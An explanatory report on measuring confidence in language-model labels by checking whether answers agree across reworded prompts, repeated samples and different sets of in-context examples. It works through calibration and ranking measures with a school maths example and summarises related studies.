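# Agreement across prompts and example sets as a measure of confidence in language-model labels

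## Judging a model's labels when the right answers are unknown

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can label data. For example, they can mark a statement as true or false, a comment as toxic or harmless, or one of two answers as better. People use them because human labelling is slow and costly. Some of the labels are wrong, and comparing them with the correct labels, or ground truth, shows which. When the correct labels are unknown, one way to judge a model's label is to ask the question again with a different prompt or set of examples and see whether the answer changes. Agreement among the answers then serves as a measure of confidence in the label.

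Suppose a language model has to mark pupils' solutions to school maths problems as true or false without an answer key. Each problem has several candidate solutions. In one problem, a baker makes 24 rolls, sells three quarters of them and then bakes 10 more, and pupils must work out how many rolls she has now. One pupil answers 16 and another answers 28. A reader can work out the right answer here (24 − 18 + 10 = 16), but the methods matter where finding the right answers would be too expensive or too hard.

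### How a prompt yields a label

Given a text, a language model computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next, called the token probability. To get a label, a researcher writes a prompt with the problem, the candidate solution and an unfinished line such as "This solution is", and looks at what the model puts next. Suppose "true" has a probability of 0.60 and "false" 0.20. The label is "true", and its probability among the two permitted labels is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) uses this calculation as one of its confidence scores. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*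 (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats that product as the standard starting point.

Most users see only one answer, which the software picks using these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how it picks. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, while at higher values it draws at random, so the same prompt can return "true" on one run and "false" on the next.

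The prompt may contain only the instruction and the item, which researchers call zero-shot labelling. It may also include an example set, such as four other solutions with their labels, before the solution to be marked. Examples matter most for a base model, which developers have trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. Given only a question, a base model may well continue with another question, because its training text includes lists of questions. After a few labelled examples, the natural continuation is a label. Developers usually train a base model further to follow instructions, and the resulting chat model will normally return "true" or "false" on request.

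### Internal and external signals

A token probability is one of several internal signals, and it is a kind of confidence score. Reading it requires either the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or an API (the interface through which a company sells access to its model) that returns the probabilities. Activations are another internal signal. They are the intermediate numbers that the network computes between prompt and prediction, and a researcher with access to the weights can train a small classifier to predict from them whether an answer is right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) could read GPT-4o's token probabilities through OpenAI's API, but they needed an open model, Gemma 3 27B, to study activations.

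Stated confidence also counts as internal here because it is the model's own report, although obtaining it requires no special access to the model. Kumaran and colleagues gave each model the question, the options and its earlier answer, and had it choose among ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

An external confidence signal comes from comparing a model's answers with one another. The simplest such signal is the agreement rate, the share of answers to one item that match the most common answer. If the model marks the 16-roll solution true in eight of ten runs, the agreement rate is 0.8. Computing it requires only sending prompts and reading replies.

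Many users have to judge a model's confidence from its answers alone. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, point out that many commercial models are available only through restricted APIs that return neither token probabilities nor activations. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) describes closed models of this kind as the most common in production use. Users can still ask these models to state their confidence, but Wang and Zhang warn that stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's knowledge, and that it shifts with the wording of the prompt. Measuring agreement across several answers takes more computation, roughly ten times as much for ten answers as for one. Like the internal signals, agreement can also miss a mistake, because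 every answer comes from the same model and may repeat it.

### What varies between the answers

The usual baseline is to sample ten times from one fixed prompt at a temperature above zero. For a one-word label, this adds little to what the token probabilities already show. At a temperature of 1, the software draws "true" with exactly its token probability, so over many runs the share of "true" among the valid labels approaches the 0.75 calculated earlier. Ten runs give a rough estimate of that number, which the API may not provide. Sampling adds more information when the model writes out its reasoning before the label, because each run may then approach the problem differently.

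One can instead change the prompt. The instruction might ask whether the solution is correct or whether a teacher should give it full marks, and the example set might contain four other solutions. According to Wang and Zhang, repeated sampling mainly captures how diverse the outputs are for one input, while changing the prompt also captures how sensitive the model is to small changes in that input. A model might mark the 28-roll solution true ten times out of ten under one wording but false under another, which repeated sampling from the first wording would not reveal.

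Comparing the labels on related items can also reveal errors. The baker has only one number of rolls, so if the model labels both the solution ending in 16 and the one ending in 28 as true, at least one label is wrong. This check needs only one label per item.

This report covers methods that change the prompt or the example set, and methods that compare related items. Researchers generally compare these methods with repeated sampling from a fixed prompt, and much of the evidence on agreement so far is about repeated sampling.

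### Testing a confidence score

To find out whether a confidence score can be trusted, researchers test it on data that has an answer key. They compute the labels and scores without the key, then use the key to check how the scores relate to correctness. The table gives an invented result for ten solutions, with ten runs on each.

| Solution | Most common label | Agreement rate | Label correct? |
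|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | 1.0 | yes |
| 2 | false | 1.0 | yes |
| 3 | false | 1.0 | yes |
| 4 | true | 1.0 | yes |
| 5 | true | 0.8 | yes |
| 6 | false | 0.8 | no |
| 7 | true | 0.8 | no |
| 8 | false | 0.8 | yes |
| 9 | true | 0.6 | no |
| 10 | true | 0.6 | no |

Six of the ten labels are correct. (All the unanimous ones are, which is kinder than real data.)

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated score satisfies P(correct | confidence = c) = c for every value c, so 80% of the labels with confidence 0.8 are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of labels with similar confidence, weighted by each group's share of the labels. In the table, the unanimous group has a gap of zero. The four labels with agreement 0.8 are right half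 the time, a gap of 0.3. The two at 0.6 are both wrong, a gap of 0.6. The ECE is therefore 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is poor.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Six correct and four wrong labels make 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong label. The four unanimous correct labels each score higher than all four wrong ones, which contributes 16 to the total. The two correct labels at 0.8 each tie with two wrong ones and score higher than the other two, which adds 6. The AUROC is 22/24, or 0.92, which is very good.

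For someone who wants to use the labels, the most practical measure is selective accuracy, which is the accuracy of only the most confident share. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026) writes it as ACC@c%. In the table, accuracy is 60% with everything kept, 75% with the top eight and 100% with the top four. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), setting aside the least confident tenth of Gemini 3.5 Flash's attempts on AppWorld, a benchmark of multi-step tasks in simulated apps, raised the success rate from 0.805 to 0.892. The rate would have reached 0.894 if every discarded attempt had been a failure, so nearly all of them were.

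The same ten scores thus rank well but are badly calibrated, partly because the agreement rate cannot fall below 0.5 when there are two possible labels. If each label were chosen by a fair coin toss, the average agreement rate over ten runs would be about 0.62, and about one item in nine would reach 0.8 or more, but those labels would be right only half the time. Agreement in eight runs out of ten measures the model's consistency, and estimating the chance that the consistent answer is correct requires other information. The mismatch also occurs in practice. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested a score that counts the distinct meanings among sampled answers. On TriviaQA trivia questions, with the small model Qwen3-1.7B reasoning before it answered, the score had an AUROC of 0.85 and an ECE of 0.35.

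Bad calibration is easy to correct with an answer key. Replacing the agreement rates 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 in the table with the accuracies 1.0, 0.5 and 0 reduces the ECE on these ten items to zero, while the AUROC stays at 0.92 because the order has not changed. Kumaran and colleagues made a more limited correction of this kind to GPT-4o's token probabilities. They fitted a single scaling factor on 1,000 questions with known answers and reached an ECE of 0.046 on four-option factual questions. Without an answer key, agreement rates still rank the items but can't be corrected this way.

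### How agreement has compared with internal signals

Cong and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the running example. They had the open model gpt-oss-20b mark pupils' answers to science questions as correct or incorrect, and treated human graders' labels as the right answers. The model's first marks were right 70.4% of the time. To measure agreement, the researchers sampled again at five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 and counted how often the new marks matched the first. Agreement and stated confidence separated right marks from wrong ones moderately well, and token probability did worst. After all three scores were calibrated on a labelled tenth of the data, agreement had the lowest ECE, at 0.029, against 0.051 for stated confidence and 0.096 for token probability. However, agreement was off by 0.279 in its worst group of scores, the largest such gap of the three, so it was poorly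 calibrated in part of its range despite its low average error. Accuracy on the most confident 60% of answers reached about 90% only with a combined score trained on human labels.

Token probability does not always perform poorly. In *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification*, Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2024) had models label political texts and news, then measured how quickly a human would find the errors by checking the least confident labels first. Checking in random order scores about 50 on their scale. Numerical self-reports scored between 46 and 55 for Flan UL2 and Llama 3.1 8B, making them nearly useless for those models, and between 59 and 66 for GPT-4o. The gap between the two highest token log-probabilities scored between 60 and 68 across all three models. Kumaran and colleagues also found that stated confidence was the weaker guide to correctness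 in all four models they tested. The best internal signal appears to depend on the model and the task. Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods that need only a model's output and found that none of those was best overall either.

Ou and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. When the model wrote out its reasoning, agreement among sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for token probability and 0.57 for stated confidence. When the model had to answer straight away, nearly all its answers were wrong, and the AUROC for agreement fell to 0.46, slightly worse than chance. An AUROC from one set of problems is therefore weak evidence about another set on which the model may be far less able, and the model's ability is hard to judge without an answer key.

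## Agreement across rewordings of one question

The most direct way to vary a prompt is to reword the question while keeping the item the same. Scoring a label this way takes four steps.

1. Write several prompts with the same meaning, or have a language model write them. For the baker solution ending in 28, one prompt could ask "Is this solution correct?" and another "Does this solution contain a mistake?"
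2. Send each prompt to the model. At temperature zero, one reply per prompt is enough, and any difference between the replies comes from the wording.
3. Map the replies to a common set of labels. "No" to the first question and "yes" to the second both become "false".
4. Take the most common label and turn the counts into a confidence score.

The mapping from replies to labels affects the agreement rate. Suppose seven of ten replies map to "false", one maps to "true" and two, such as "It depends on the method", fit neither label. The agreement rate is 0.7 if the user keeps the unusable replies in the total and 0.875 if the user drops them. Keeping them is more cautious, but either rule works as long as the user applies it to every item.

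### Turning votes into a score

The agreement rate depends only on the most common answer. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, compared it with two scores that also depend on how the remaining votes fall. Let N be the number of answers, n₁ and n₂ the votes for the most common and second most common answer, pᵢ the share of votes for answer i, and K the number of possible answers. The three scores are:

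- agreement rate = n₁ / N
- entropy score = 1 − H / log K, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ
- gap = (n₁ − n₂) / N

H is the entropy of the votes, a measure of how spread out they are. It is zero when all the votes agree and reaches its maximum, log K, when they divide equally among all K answers. Dividing H by log K and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score between 0 (evenly spread) and 1 (unanimous).

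Suppose the model now has to name the kind of mistake a pupil made, choosing from six labels such as "misread the question" and "arithmetic slip". (The pupil who answered 28 probably added the 10 new rolls to the 18 sold instead of the 6 left.) Ten wordings produce these invented votes for two solutions:

| Solution | Votes for the six labels | Agreement rate | Entropy score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
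| A | 5, 4, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.1 |
| B | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.4 |

A and B have the same agreement rate. The gap between the top two labels is larger for B, while the entropy score is higher for A, where nine of the ten votes fall on two labels. Which score is better depends on the kind of errors the model makes. If it mostly confuses two similar labels, A is the riskier item and the gap is the better warning. If its errors are mostly guesses, B is riskier and the entropy score is the better warning.

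The entropy score also depends on the divisor. Lyu and colleagues used the number of distinct answers that came up, since many of their questions had no fixed list of answers. With that divisor, A scores 0.14 and B scores 0.16, which reverses their order. Entropy scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same divisor.

The choice among the three scores matters much less when there are two labels. The gap is then twice the agreement rate minus 1, and the entropy score also rises with the agreement rate, so all three rank the items in the same order and have the same AUROC. Their calibration still differs. When eight of ten votes agree, the agreement rate is 0.8, the gap is 0.6 and the entropy score is 0.28, and at most one of these can match the accuracy of labels with that vote split.

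### How well repeated sampling does

Lyu and colleagues drew 40 answers from one fixed prompt at a temperature of 0.4, so their results are the baseline for judging whether rewording helps. They tested eleven models on nine datasets of reasoning problems, including school maths, questions that need several facts, planning and family relationships.

Their main measure was the Brier score, the average of (confidence − correctness)², where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25 no matter which answers are right, so 0.25 is a useful baseline. The table gives six of the eleven models.

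| Model | Agreement rate | Entropy score | Gap | Best internal signal tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.154 (stated confidence) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.271 (stated confidence) |
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.179 (self-check with eight examples) |
| Llama 70B | 0.154 | 0.182 | 0.165 | 0.252 (token probability) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.183 | 0.205 | 0.191 | 0.324 (token probability) |
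| OLMo 7B, tuned on instructions and human preferences | 0.268 | 0.253 | 0.259 | 0.523 (token probability) |

(In the self-check, the model judges whether its own answer is true, and the probability of the word "True" is the score.)

All three scores beat the internal signals on average for each of the eleven models. For the open models, though, the only internal signal compared was token probability, which did very badly. For the model in the last row of the table, a constant 0.5 would have beaten all three scores. Larger Llama models had better scores than smaller ones, and instruction tuning generally made the scores worse.

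The agreement rate worked best for Codex and most of the open models, while the gap or the entropy score worked best for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Lyu and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences explains the difference, but they could check this on only one pair of models. These results are weak guidance for someone labelling data with a newer model.

Asking the model to reason before answering improved calibration for the larger models. Sampling more answers also helped. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the Brier score fell sharply over the first few answers and usually levelled off after 15 to 20. Three to five answers were much better than one, so a user with many items to label doesn't need forty for each.

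### What rewording adds

An early test of rewording came from Portillo Wightman, Delucia and Dredze (2023), in *Strength in Numbers*. They put questions from ten multiple-choice datasets to three models, T0, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3, using several prompts for each question. People wrote some of the prompts and a language model generated more, because a larger number of prompts allows a finer score. (Four prompts can only produce agreement rates in steps of a quarter.)

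*Strength in Numbers* scores the answers in two ways. One combines the log probabilities of an answer across the prompts that agree on it. The other needs only the answers and treats their diversity as a sign of low confidence. The model is more confident if ten prompts all return "eggplant" than if five return "potato" and the others return five different vegetables, which is the pattern of votes for solution B above.

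Confidence based on several prompts was better calibrated than the log probability of the answer to a single prompt. However, the score based on several prompts used both more answers and different wordings. A fair test of rewording has to compare it with repeated sampling from one prompt, which also provides many answers.

Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) made that comparison in *Just rephrase it!*. They tested three small open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, on three sets of multiple-choice science questions. A separate copy of the same model rewrote each question in one of four ways, without seeing the answer options. The lightest only replaced words with synonyms, turning "part of the digestive system" into "region of the gastrointestinal tract". Two others changed the sentence structure to increasing degrees, and the heaviest, called expansion, added context and detail. The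 researchers normally used ten rewritten versions of each question.

With sampling on, they compared repeated answers to the original question with answers to reworded ones. The table gives the AUROC for repeated sampling, followed by the range across the four kinds of rewording.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.600 → 0.820–0.864 | 0.695 → 0.911–0.942 | 0.636 → 0.794–0.821 |
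| Llama 2 7B | 0.602 → 0.620–0.690 | 0.730 → 0.791–0.835 | 0.617 → 0.696–0.721 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.753 → 0.669–0.743 | 0.865 → 0.741–0.845 | 0.720 → 0.574–0.706 |

Rewording raised the AUROC in all 24 comparisons for the two 7B models and lowered it in all 12 for the 13B model. Repeated sampling already worked well for the 13B model and poorly for Mistral 7B, which had much more to gain. Three models are too few to show whether size was the reason. Yang and colleagues advise users to check whether rewording suits their model and task, which requires some items with known answers.

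They also tried rewording at temperature zero and compared it with the token probabilities for the original question. The best kind of rewording had a higher AUROC than the token probabilities in all nine combinations of model and dataset. But the most common answer across the rewordings was less accurate than the answer to the original question in eight of the nine. On ARC-Challenge, Mistral 7B's AUROC rose from 0.741 to 0.847 while its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 60.2%. The Brier score, which takes both into account, was better for token probability in seven combinations and for rewording in two.

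Fourteen points of accuracy is a lot to lose for a better ranking if the goal is good labels. One way to avoid this loss is to keep the label from the original wording and score it by the share of rewordings that return the same label. Yang and colleagues measured a different score, so their AUROC figures may not apply to this one.

### Why counting answers can recover a probability

Yang and colleagues also explain why the share of agreeing answers should behave like a probability, even when the model answers at temperature zero, where no chance is involved. They prove this for questions with two possible answers.

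For the labels "true" and "false", the last layer of the network outputs a number, here called the margin, m. The answer is "true" if m is positive and "false" if it is negative. The token probability of "true" is 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). In the example from the opening section, "true" was three times as probable as "false", so the margin was about 1.1 and the probability of "true" was 0.75.

A rewording shifts the margin to m + ε, and the model still answers "true" as long as m + ε is above zero. Suppose the shifts follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one, centred on zero with a scale of 1. The proportion of rewordings that keep the margin positive is then exactly 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), or 0.75 in the example. A user who sees only the answers can therefore use the proportion that are "true" to estimate the token probability that the API does not return.

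The result depends on how far the rewordings shift the margin. If the shifts have scale s instead of 1, the agreement rate becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−m/s)). In the example, minor rewordings with s = 0.25 would agree 99% of the time and major ones with s = 2 only 63% of the time, although the token probability is 0.75 in both cases. Yang and colleagues checked the assumed distribution with 100 rewordings per question for Mistral 7B on ARC-Challenge and found that it held approximately. They note that the scale is unknown in general.

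In this theory, sampling from a fixed prompt also shifts the margin randomly. When sampling and rewording are combined, the scale of the shifts is √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ is the scale from sampling and s₂ is the scale from rewording. If both are 1, expected agreement in the example falls from 0.75 to about 0.69. Rewording thus pulls confidence towards 0.5, which makes it more accurate if the model is overconfident and less accurate otherwise.

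The theory accounts for the better calibration, but not for the better ranking. If rewording shifted the margin by similar amounts on every question, it would lower all the scores without changing their order, and the AUROC would stay the same, but in fact it changed a great deal. Rewording may have larger effects on questions that are hard for the model. A garbled rewording can also scatter the answers and make the most common one wrong, with a low agreement rate. Such errors are easy to detect, so they increase the AUROC, even though the original wording might not have caused them. The loss of accuracy suggests that this explains at least some of the gain.

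### Rewording the item itself

In many labelling tasks the item is a text, and one can reword the text instead of the question. Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025) do this in *Perceived Confidence Scoring for Data Annotation with Zero-Shot LLMs* with three fixed changes: switching sentences between the active and passive voice, replacing words with synonyms, and introducing a double negation. The model labels the original and the three altered versions. If it labels three of the four versions biased and one unbiased, the score is 0.75 for "biased" and 0.25 for "unbiased".

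So far this is an ordinary agreement rate over four texts. Perceived Confidence Scoring then gives each version a weight:

score of a label = (sum of the weights of the versions that received it) / (sum of all the weights)

Suppose the weights are 0.4 for the original, 0.3 for the change of voice, 0.2 for synonyms and 0.1 for double negation. If only the synonym version is labeled "unbiased", the score for "biased" is 0.8. If only the double-negation version is, the score is 0.9, because that version has a lower weight. The method can also combine several models, each with its own weight.

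A search procedure finds the weights by trying many combinations and keeping those that reproduce the most human labels on a training set. It also learns a threshold for each label, and the method assigns a label only if its score exceeds that threshold. The method can run without human labels if it uses equal weights and no thresholds, but the published gains come from the trained version.

Salimian and colleagues tested the method on news articles, celebrity and political stories, and short texts with positive, negative or neutral sentiment, with 135 to 405 items in each set. Compared with labelling the original text once, average accuracy rose by 4.96% for Llama 3 8B, 10.52% for Mistral 7B and 9.39% for Gemma 2 9B. With all three models together, the method was 7.75% more accurate than a majority vote among them. These gains in accuracy do not establish whether labels with a score of 0.9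 are right more often than labels with a score of 0.7, or how much of the improvement came from varying the text and how much from fitting weights and thresholds to human labels.

### The consistency hypothesis

All of these scores assume that right answers resemble a model's other answers more than wrong ones do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) call this assumption the consistency hypothesis and turn it into testable statements in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*. They measure the similarity of each pair of answers to a question from 0 to 1, for instance by the proportion of words the two share. The hypothesis has three versions, each of which compares two averages.

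| Version | Average similarity of a correct answer to | must be greater than that of an incorrect answer to |
|---|---|---|
| Sim-Correct | the other correct answers | the correct answers |
| Sim-Separate | the other correct answers | the other incorrect answers |
| Sim-Any | all other answers | all other answers |

Xiao and colleagues use a one-sided t-test, which estimates whether a difference between two averages is larger than chance would produce, and count a version as verified when p is 0.05 or less. They can apply the test to a single question, a group of questions or a whole dataset. A single question often has too few answers for a clear result. A whole dataset has enough, but a difference in its overall averages may not hold for individual questions, and a confidence score has to work on individual questions. As a compromise, they divide the dataset into as many groups as possible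 while the test still succeeds in at least 80% of them. A larger number of groups means the hypothesis is closer to holding for each question.

They ran these tests on eight datasets covering question answering, summarising and translating questions into database queries, and report that the hypothesis generally held across them. For example, when they drew 30 answers per question from IBM's Granite model on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the average similarity was notably higher for correct answers in all three versions. They regard Sim-Any as the most useful version because it compares an answer with all the others, which can be done without knowing which are correct. Without any training data, confidence scores built on it could outperform the closest existing methods.

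The hypothesis is much simpler for one-word labels, since two labels are either identical (similarity 1) or different (similarity 0). If the only options are "true" and "false", Sim-Correct always holds when an item has enough answers of both kinds to compare. Sim-Separate never holds, because the wrong labels match one another as perfectly as the right ones do. Sim-Any holds for an item exactly when the majority label is correct, which is what the user wanted to find out.

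An average over many items can hide exceptions. For example, ten true-or-false items might each have ten answers, with the correct label getting nine votes on nine of the items and one vote on the tenth. Across all ten items, the average similarity to other answers is 0.88 for correct answers and 0.44 for incorrect ones, so Sim-Any passes easily. But the wrong label on the tenth item has an agreement rate of 0.9. If every answer to an item is wrong, there is no correct answer to compare, so a test of that item alone cannot count against the hypothesis.

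Disagreement can also mislead, because differing answers are not always mistakes. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) points out that a prompt may have several adequate answers with different meanings. This can also be true of labels. Some readers would find a sarcastic comment toxic and others harmless, so a model that returns both labels may be reflecting a real ambiguity in the task. A low agreement rate does not distinguish such an item from one the model cannot interpret.

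### Good and bad rewordings

A rewording is useful only if the correct label stays the same. Suppose someone rewrites the baker problem so that she "keeps three quarters" of her 24 rolls instead of selling them. She then has 18 left, bakes 10 more and ends up with 28. A model that marks the 28-roll solution true is correct for this wording, but the original problem has a different answer. If two of ten rewordings contain this error and the model judges every version correctly, the agreement rate drops to 0.8 because of the rewording errors.

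Published examples have similar faults. To illustrate double negation, Salimian and colleagues turn "strongly criticized" into "didn't weakly criticize", which could also describe someone who did not criticise at all. One of their synonym examples changes "criticized" to "condemned", which hardly changes the facts but makes the tone harsher, and tone is part of what a bias or sentiment label describes. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the original question asks where chemical changes to food begin, and the correct option is saliva in the mouth. The expanded version asks which organ starts them "through enzyme secretion". Two of the wrong options begin with "enzymes", so the rewording may steer the model towards them. Yang and colleagues got their best Brier score with about five rewordings. Accuracy fell slightly as they used more rewordings, and they suggest this may be because some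 rewordings destroy the meaning.

Rewordings that change too little cause the opposite problem. Ten prompts that differ only in a comma will nearly always get the same label at temperature zero, so the agreement rate will be close to 1 whether the label is right or wrong. In the theory above, small rewordings like these produced 99% agreement on a label with a probability of 0.75. Larger changes are a stronger test of the label but are more likely to alter the question. If the model makes the same error under every wording, agreement will not reveal it, even with ten varied wordings that all keep the question's meaning.

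Rewording the instruction is easier to control than rewording the item. A person can use the same ten versions of "Is this solution correct?" for 10,000 solutions, and can read all ten beforehand to look for small differences in meaning. For example, "Would a teacher give this solution full marks?" is a slightly different question because a teacher may take off marks for missing working. Rewording each solution ten times would produce 100,000 texts, which is too many to read.

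Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, reworded only the instruction, in ten ways, and left the questions unchanged to avoid introducing ambiguity. They list as a limitation the difficulty of making bolder changes without altering the meaning. They studied how changes in language affect ten other confidence scores, including token probability and stated confidence, in eleven models answering factual questions.

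One of their measures, robustness, is 1 minus the standard deviation of a score across instructions that led to the same answer. It ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 on two of their four datasets, SciQ and PopQA, so the scores hardly changed. Rewording the instruction may still be useful, because robustness leaves out the cases in which a new instruction changed the answer, and an agreement rate counts those cases.

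The second result is more troubling for the internal signals. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and checked whether confidence differed more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. This measure, which they call sensitivity, ranged from 0.00 to 0.25 on the same two datasets. For stated confidence it was 0.03 and 0.07. A model may therefore state almost the same confidence in two contradictory answers to a question. Such a score may reflect how hard the question is but be of little use for deciding which answer to trust.

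Two answers get different vote shares whenever their vote counts differ. If "true" has eight votes and "false" has two, their shares are 0.8 and 0.2. Xia and colleagues left agreement-based scores out of their tests because their measures already rely on comparing several answers to each question. They also warn that such scores are not automatically better. For instance, two contradictory answers with equal votes would receive the same confidence.

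## Agreement across different example sets

Besides rewording a prompt, a user can change the labelled examples in it. Suppose a prompt shows four marked solutions and then asks about the baker solution ending in 28. Swapping those four for others leaves the item and the instruction unchanged, so it cannot garble the question. If the label changes, it depended on the examples as well as on the solution.

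### Why the examples matter

A model infers its task from the examples, which researchers call in-context learning. Consider a third pupil who writes "Three quarters of 24 is 16, so she has 16 rolls." The answer is right but the working is wrong. If the examples include a similar solution, the model can infer from a "true" label that only the final answer counts, or from a "false" label that the working counts too. If no example has a right answer with wrong working, the examples fit both rules and the model has to guess.

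*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested the effect of such ambiguity on two Qwen models, the larger with 235 billion parameters. The models completed pairs such as a country and its sport, or a company and a person linked to it. Each comparison changed only the examples, keeping their number, the prompt template and the test questions the same. The models were more accurate with examples that identified the task than with ambiguous ones, and the gap generally grew with the number of examples.

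Examples also show the format of the label, such as "true" rather than "Yes, well done". The correct label for a new item doesn't depend on how many examples carry each label or on the order of the examples. A model may still favour the label that most of the examples have (majority-label bias) or the labels nearest the end of the prompt (recency bias). Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrate to Discriminate*, credit Zhao and colleagues (2021) with a simple method for estimating and correcting both biases.

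### Sensitivity in older and newer models

Early models could be extremely sensitive to the order of the examples in a prompt. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recounts a 2022 study by Lu and colleagues in which accuracy ranged from close to random guessing to close to the best published results, depending on the order.

In *The ICL Consistency Test*, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) measured how often individual labels change. They labelled each of 600 items under 96 set-ups. The items came from ANLI, a dataset in which a model reads a short text and decides whether a claim about it is true, false or inconclusive. The set-ups combined choices such as two or five examples, balanced or random labels, examples that all had the same label, examples from another task, and one of several instructions.

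Their measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a model labels half the solutions true under each of two prompts, and the two sets of labels match on 80% of the solutions. Labels assigned at random at the same rate would match on 50%, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

Weber and colleagues tested four sizes of Llama, from 7B to 65B, and an instruction-tuned version of each. When they changed a single choice in the set-up, agreement between the predictions before and after never exceeded a kappa of 0.75. The large models' accuracy ranged from below chance to 67%, depending on the set-up. Switching between good and poor instructions had a large effect on the predictions, while balancing the labels had relatively little. Instruction-tuned models were more consistent overall, and only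 their consistency improved with size.

Newer models appear steadier, at least in overall accuracy. Li and colleagues tested 14 open models with up to 27 billion parameters, along with GPT-5-nano. For each dataset, they drew ten example sets, put each into ten orders, and measured the accuracy of all 100 prompts on 500 test items. On average, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.25 percentage points when only the set changed and 1.97 points when only the order changed. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples (2.3 points against 2.0).

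*Beyond Grey-Box Assumptions* (Krasheninnikov, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of choosing 20 items for people to label. For each test item, the prompt included the five of those 20 that were most similar to it. The best and worst methods differed in average accuracy by about one percentage point with instruction-tuned Qwen3 8B and 14B, and by almost five points with the 0.6B version.

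However, labels can change even when accuracy stays the same. If two example sets each give 80% accuracy but cause errors on entirely different items, their labels will differ on 40% of all items. Someone using agreement as a confidence score needs to know how many labels change. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) measured this when it moved a block of examples to other places in the prompt, but the results above for the newest models are about accuracy.

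### From example sets to a score

*Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models* (Ling, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the main method for scoring an item across example sets.

1. Draw L example sets from a pool of labelled examples. The pool must not include the item itself, since the model could then copy its label.
2. Put the same item and instruction after each set, and send the L prompts to the model.
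3. Record the probability of each label under each set. If the API returns no probabilities, record the label as a vote.
4. Average the probabilities, or count the votes, to get a final label and a score.

The result is a matrix with a row for each label and a column for each set. With four sets, the baker solution ending in 28 might produce these invented probabilities:

| Label | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Average |
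|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| false | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

At temperature zero, the model returns "true" with the first three example sets and "false" with the fourth, so the agreement rate is 0.75. The average probability of "true" is lower, at 0.60, because the model barely favours "true" with set 3 and clearly favours "false" with set 4. Either number can serve as a confidence score, but a threshold chosen for one will not suit the other.

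### Drawing the sets

A set needs enough examples to make the task clear. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the first-generation LLaMA 7B on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Going from one example to eight raised accuracy from 74.0% to 95.4%. The calibration error of the token probabilities rose from 0.098 to 0.132 with two examples, then fell to 0.064 with eight. Repeating an example instead of adding new ones gave at most 82% accuracy. But more examples do not always help. In *Delta-KNN* (2025), which used language models to detect Alzheimer's disease, accuracy peaked at four examples and then fluctuated.

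Wang and Xia (2025), in *Stability of In-Context Learning*, give a precise condition for when sets are large enough. Draw two sets of K examples independently, and let p and p′ be the label probabilities they produce for the same item. The model is stable at size K if

P( d(p, p′) ≤ τ ) ≥ 1 − ξ

where d measures the distance between the two distributions, τ is the largest acceptable distance and ξ is the acceptable failure rate. With two labels, d can simply be the difference in the probability of "true". Setting τ = 0.05 and ξ = 0.1 then requires at least 90% of pairs of sets to give probabilities within 0.05 of each other.

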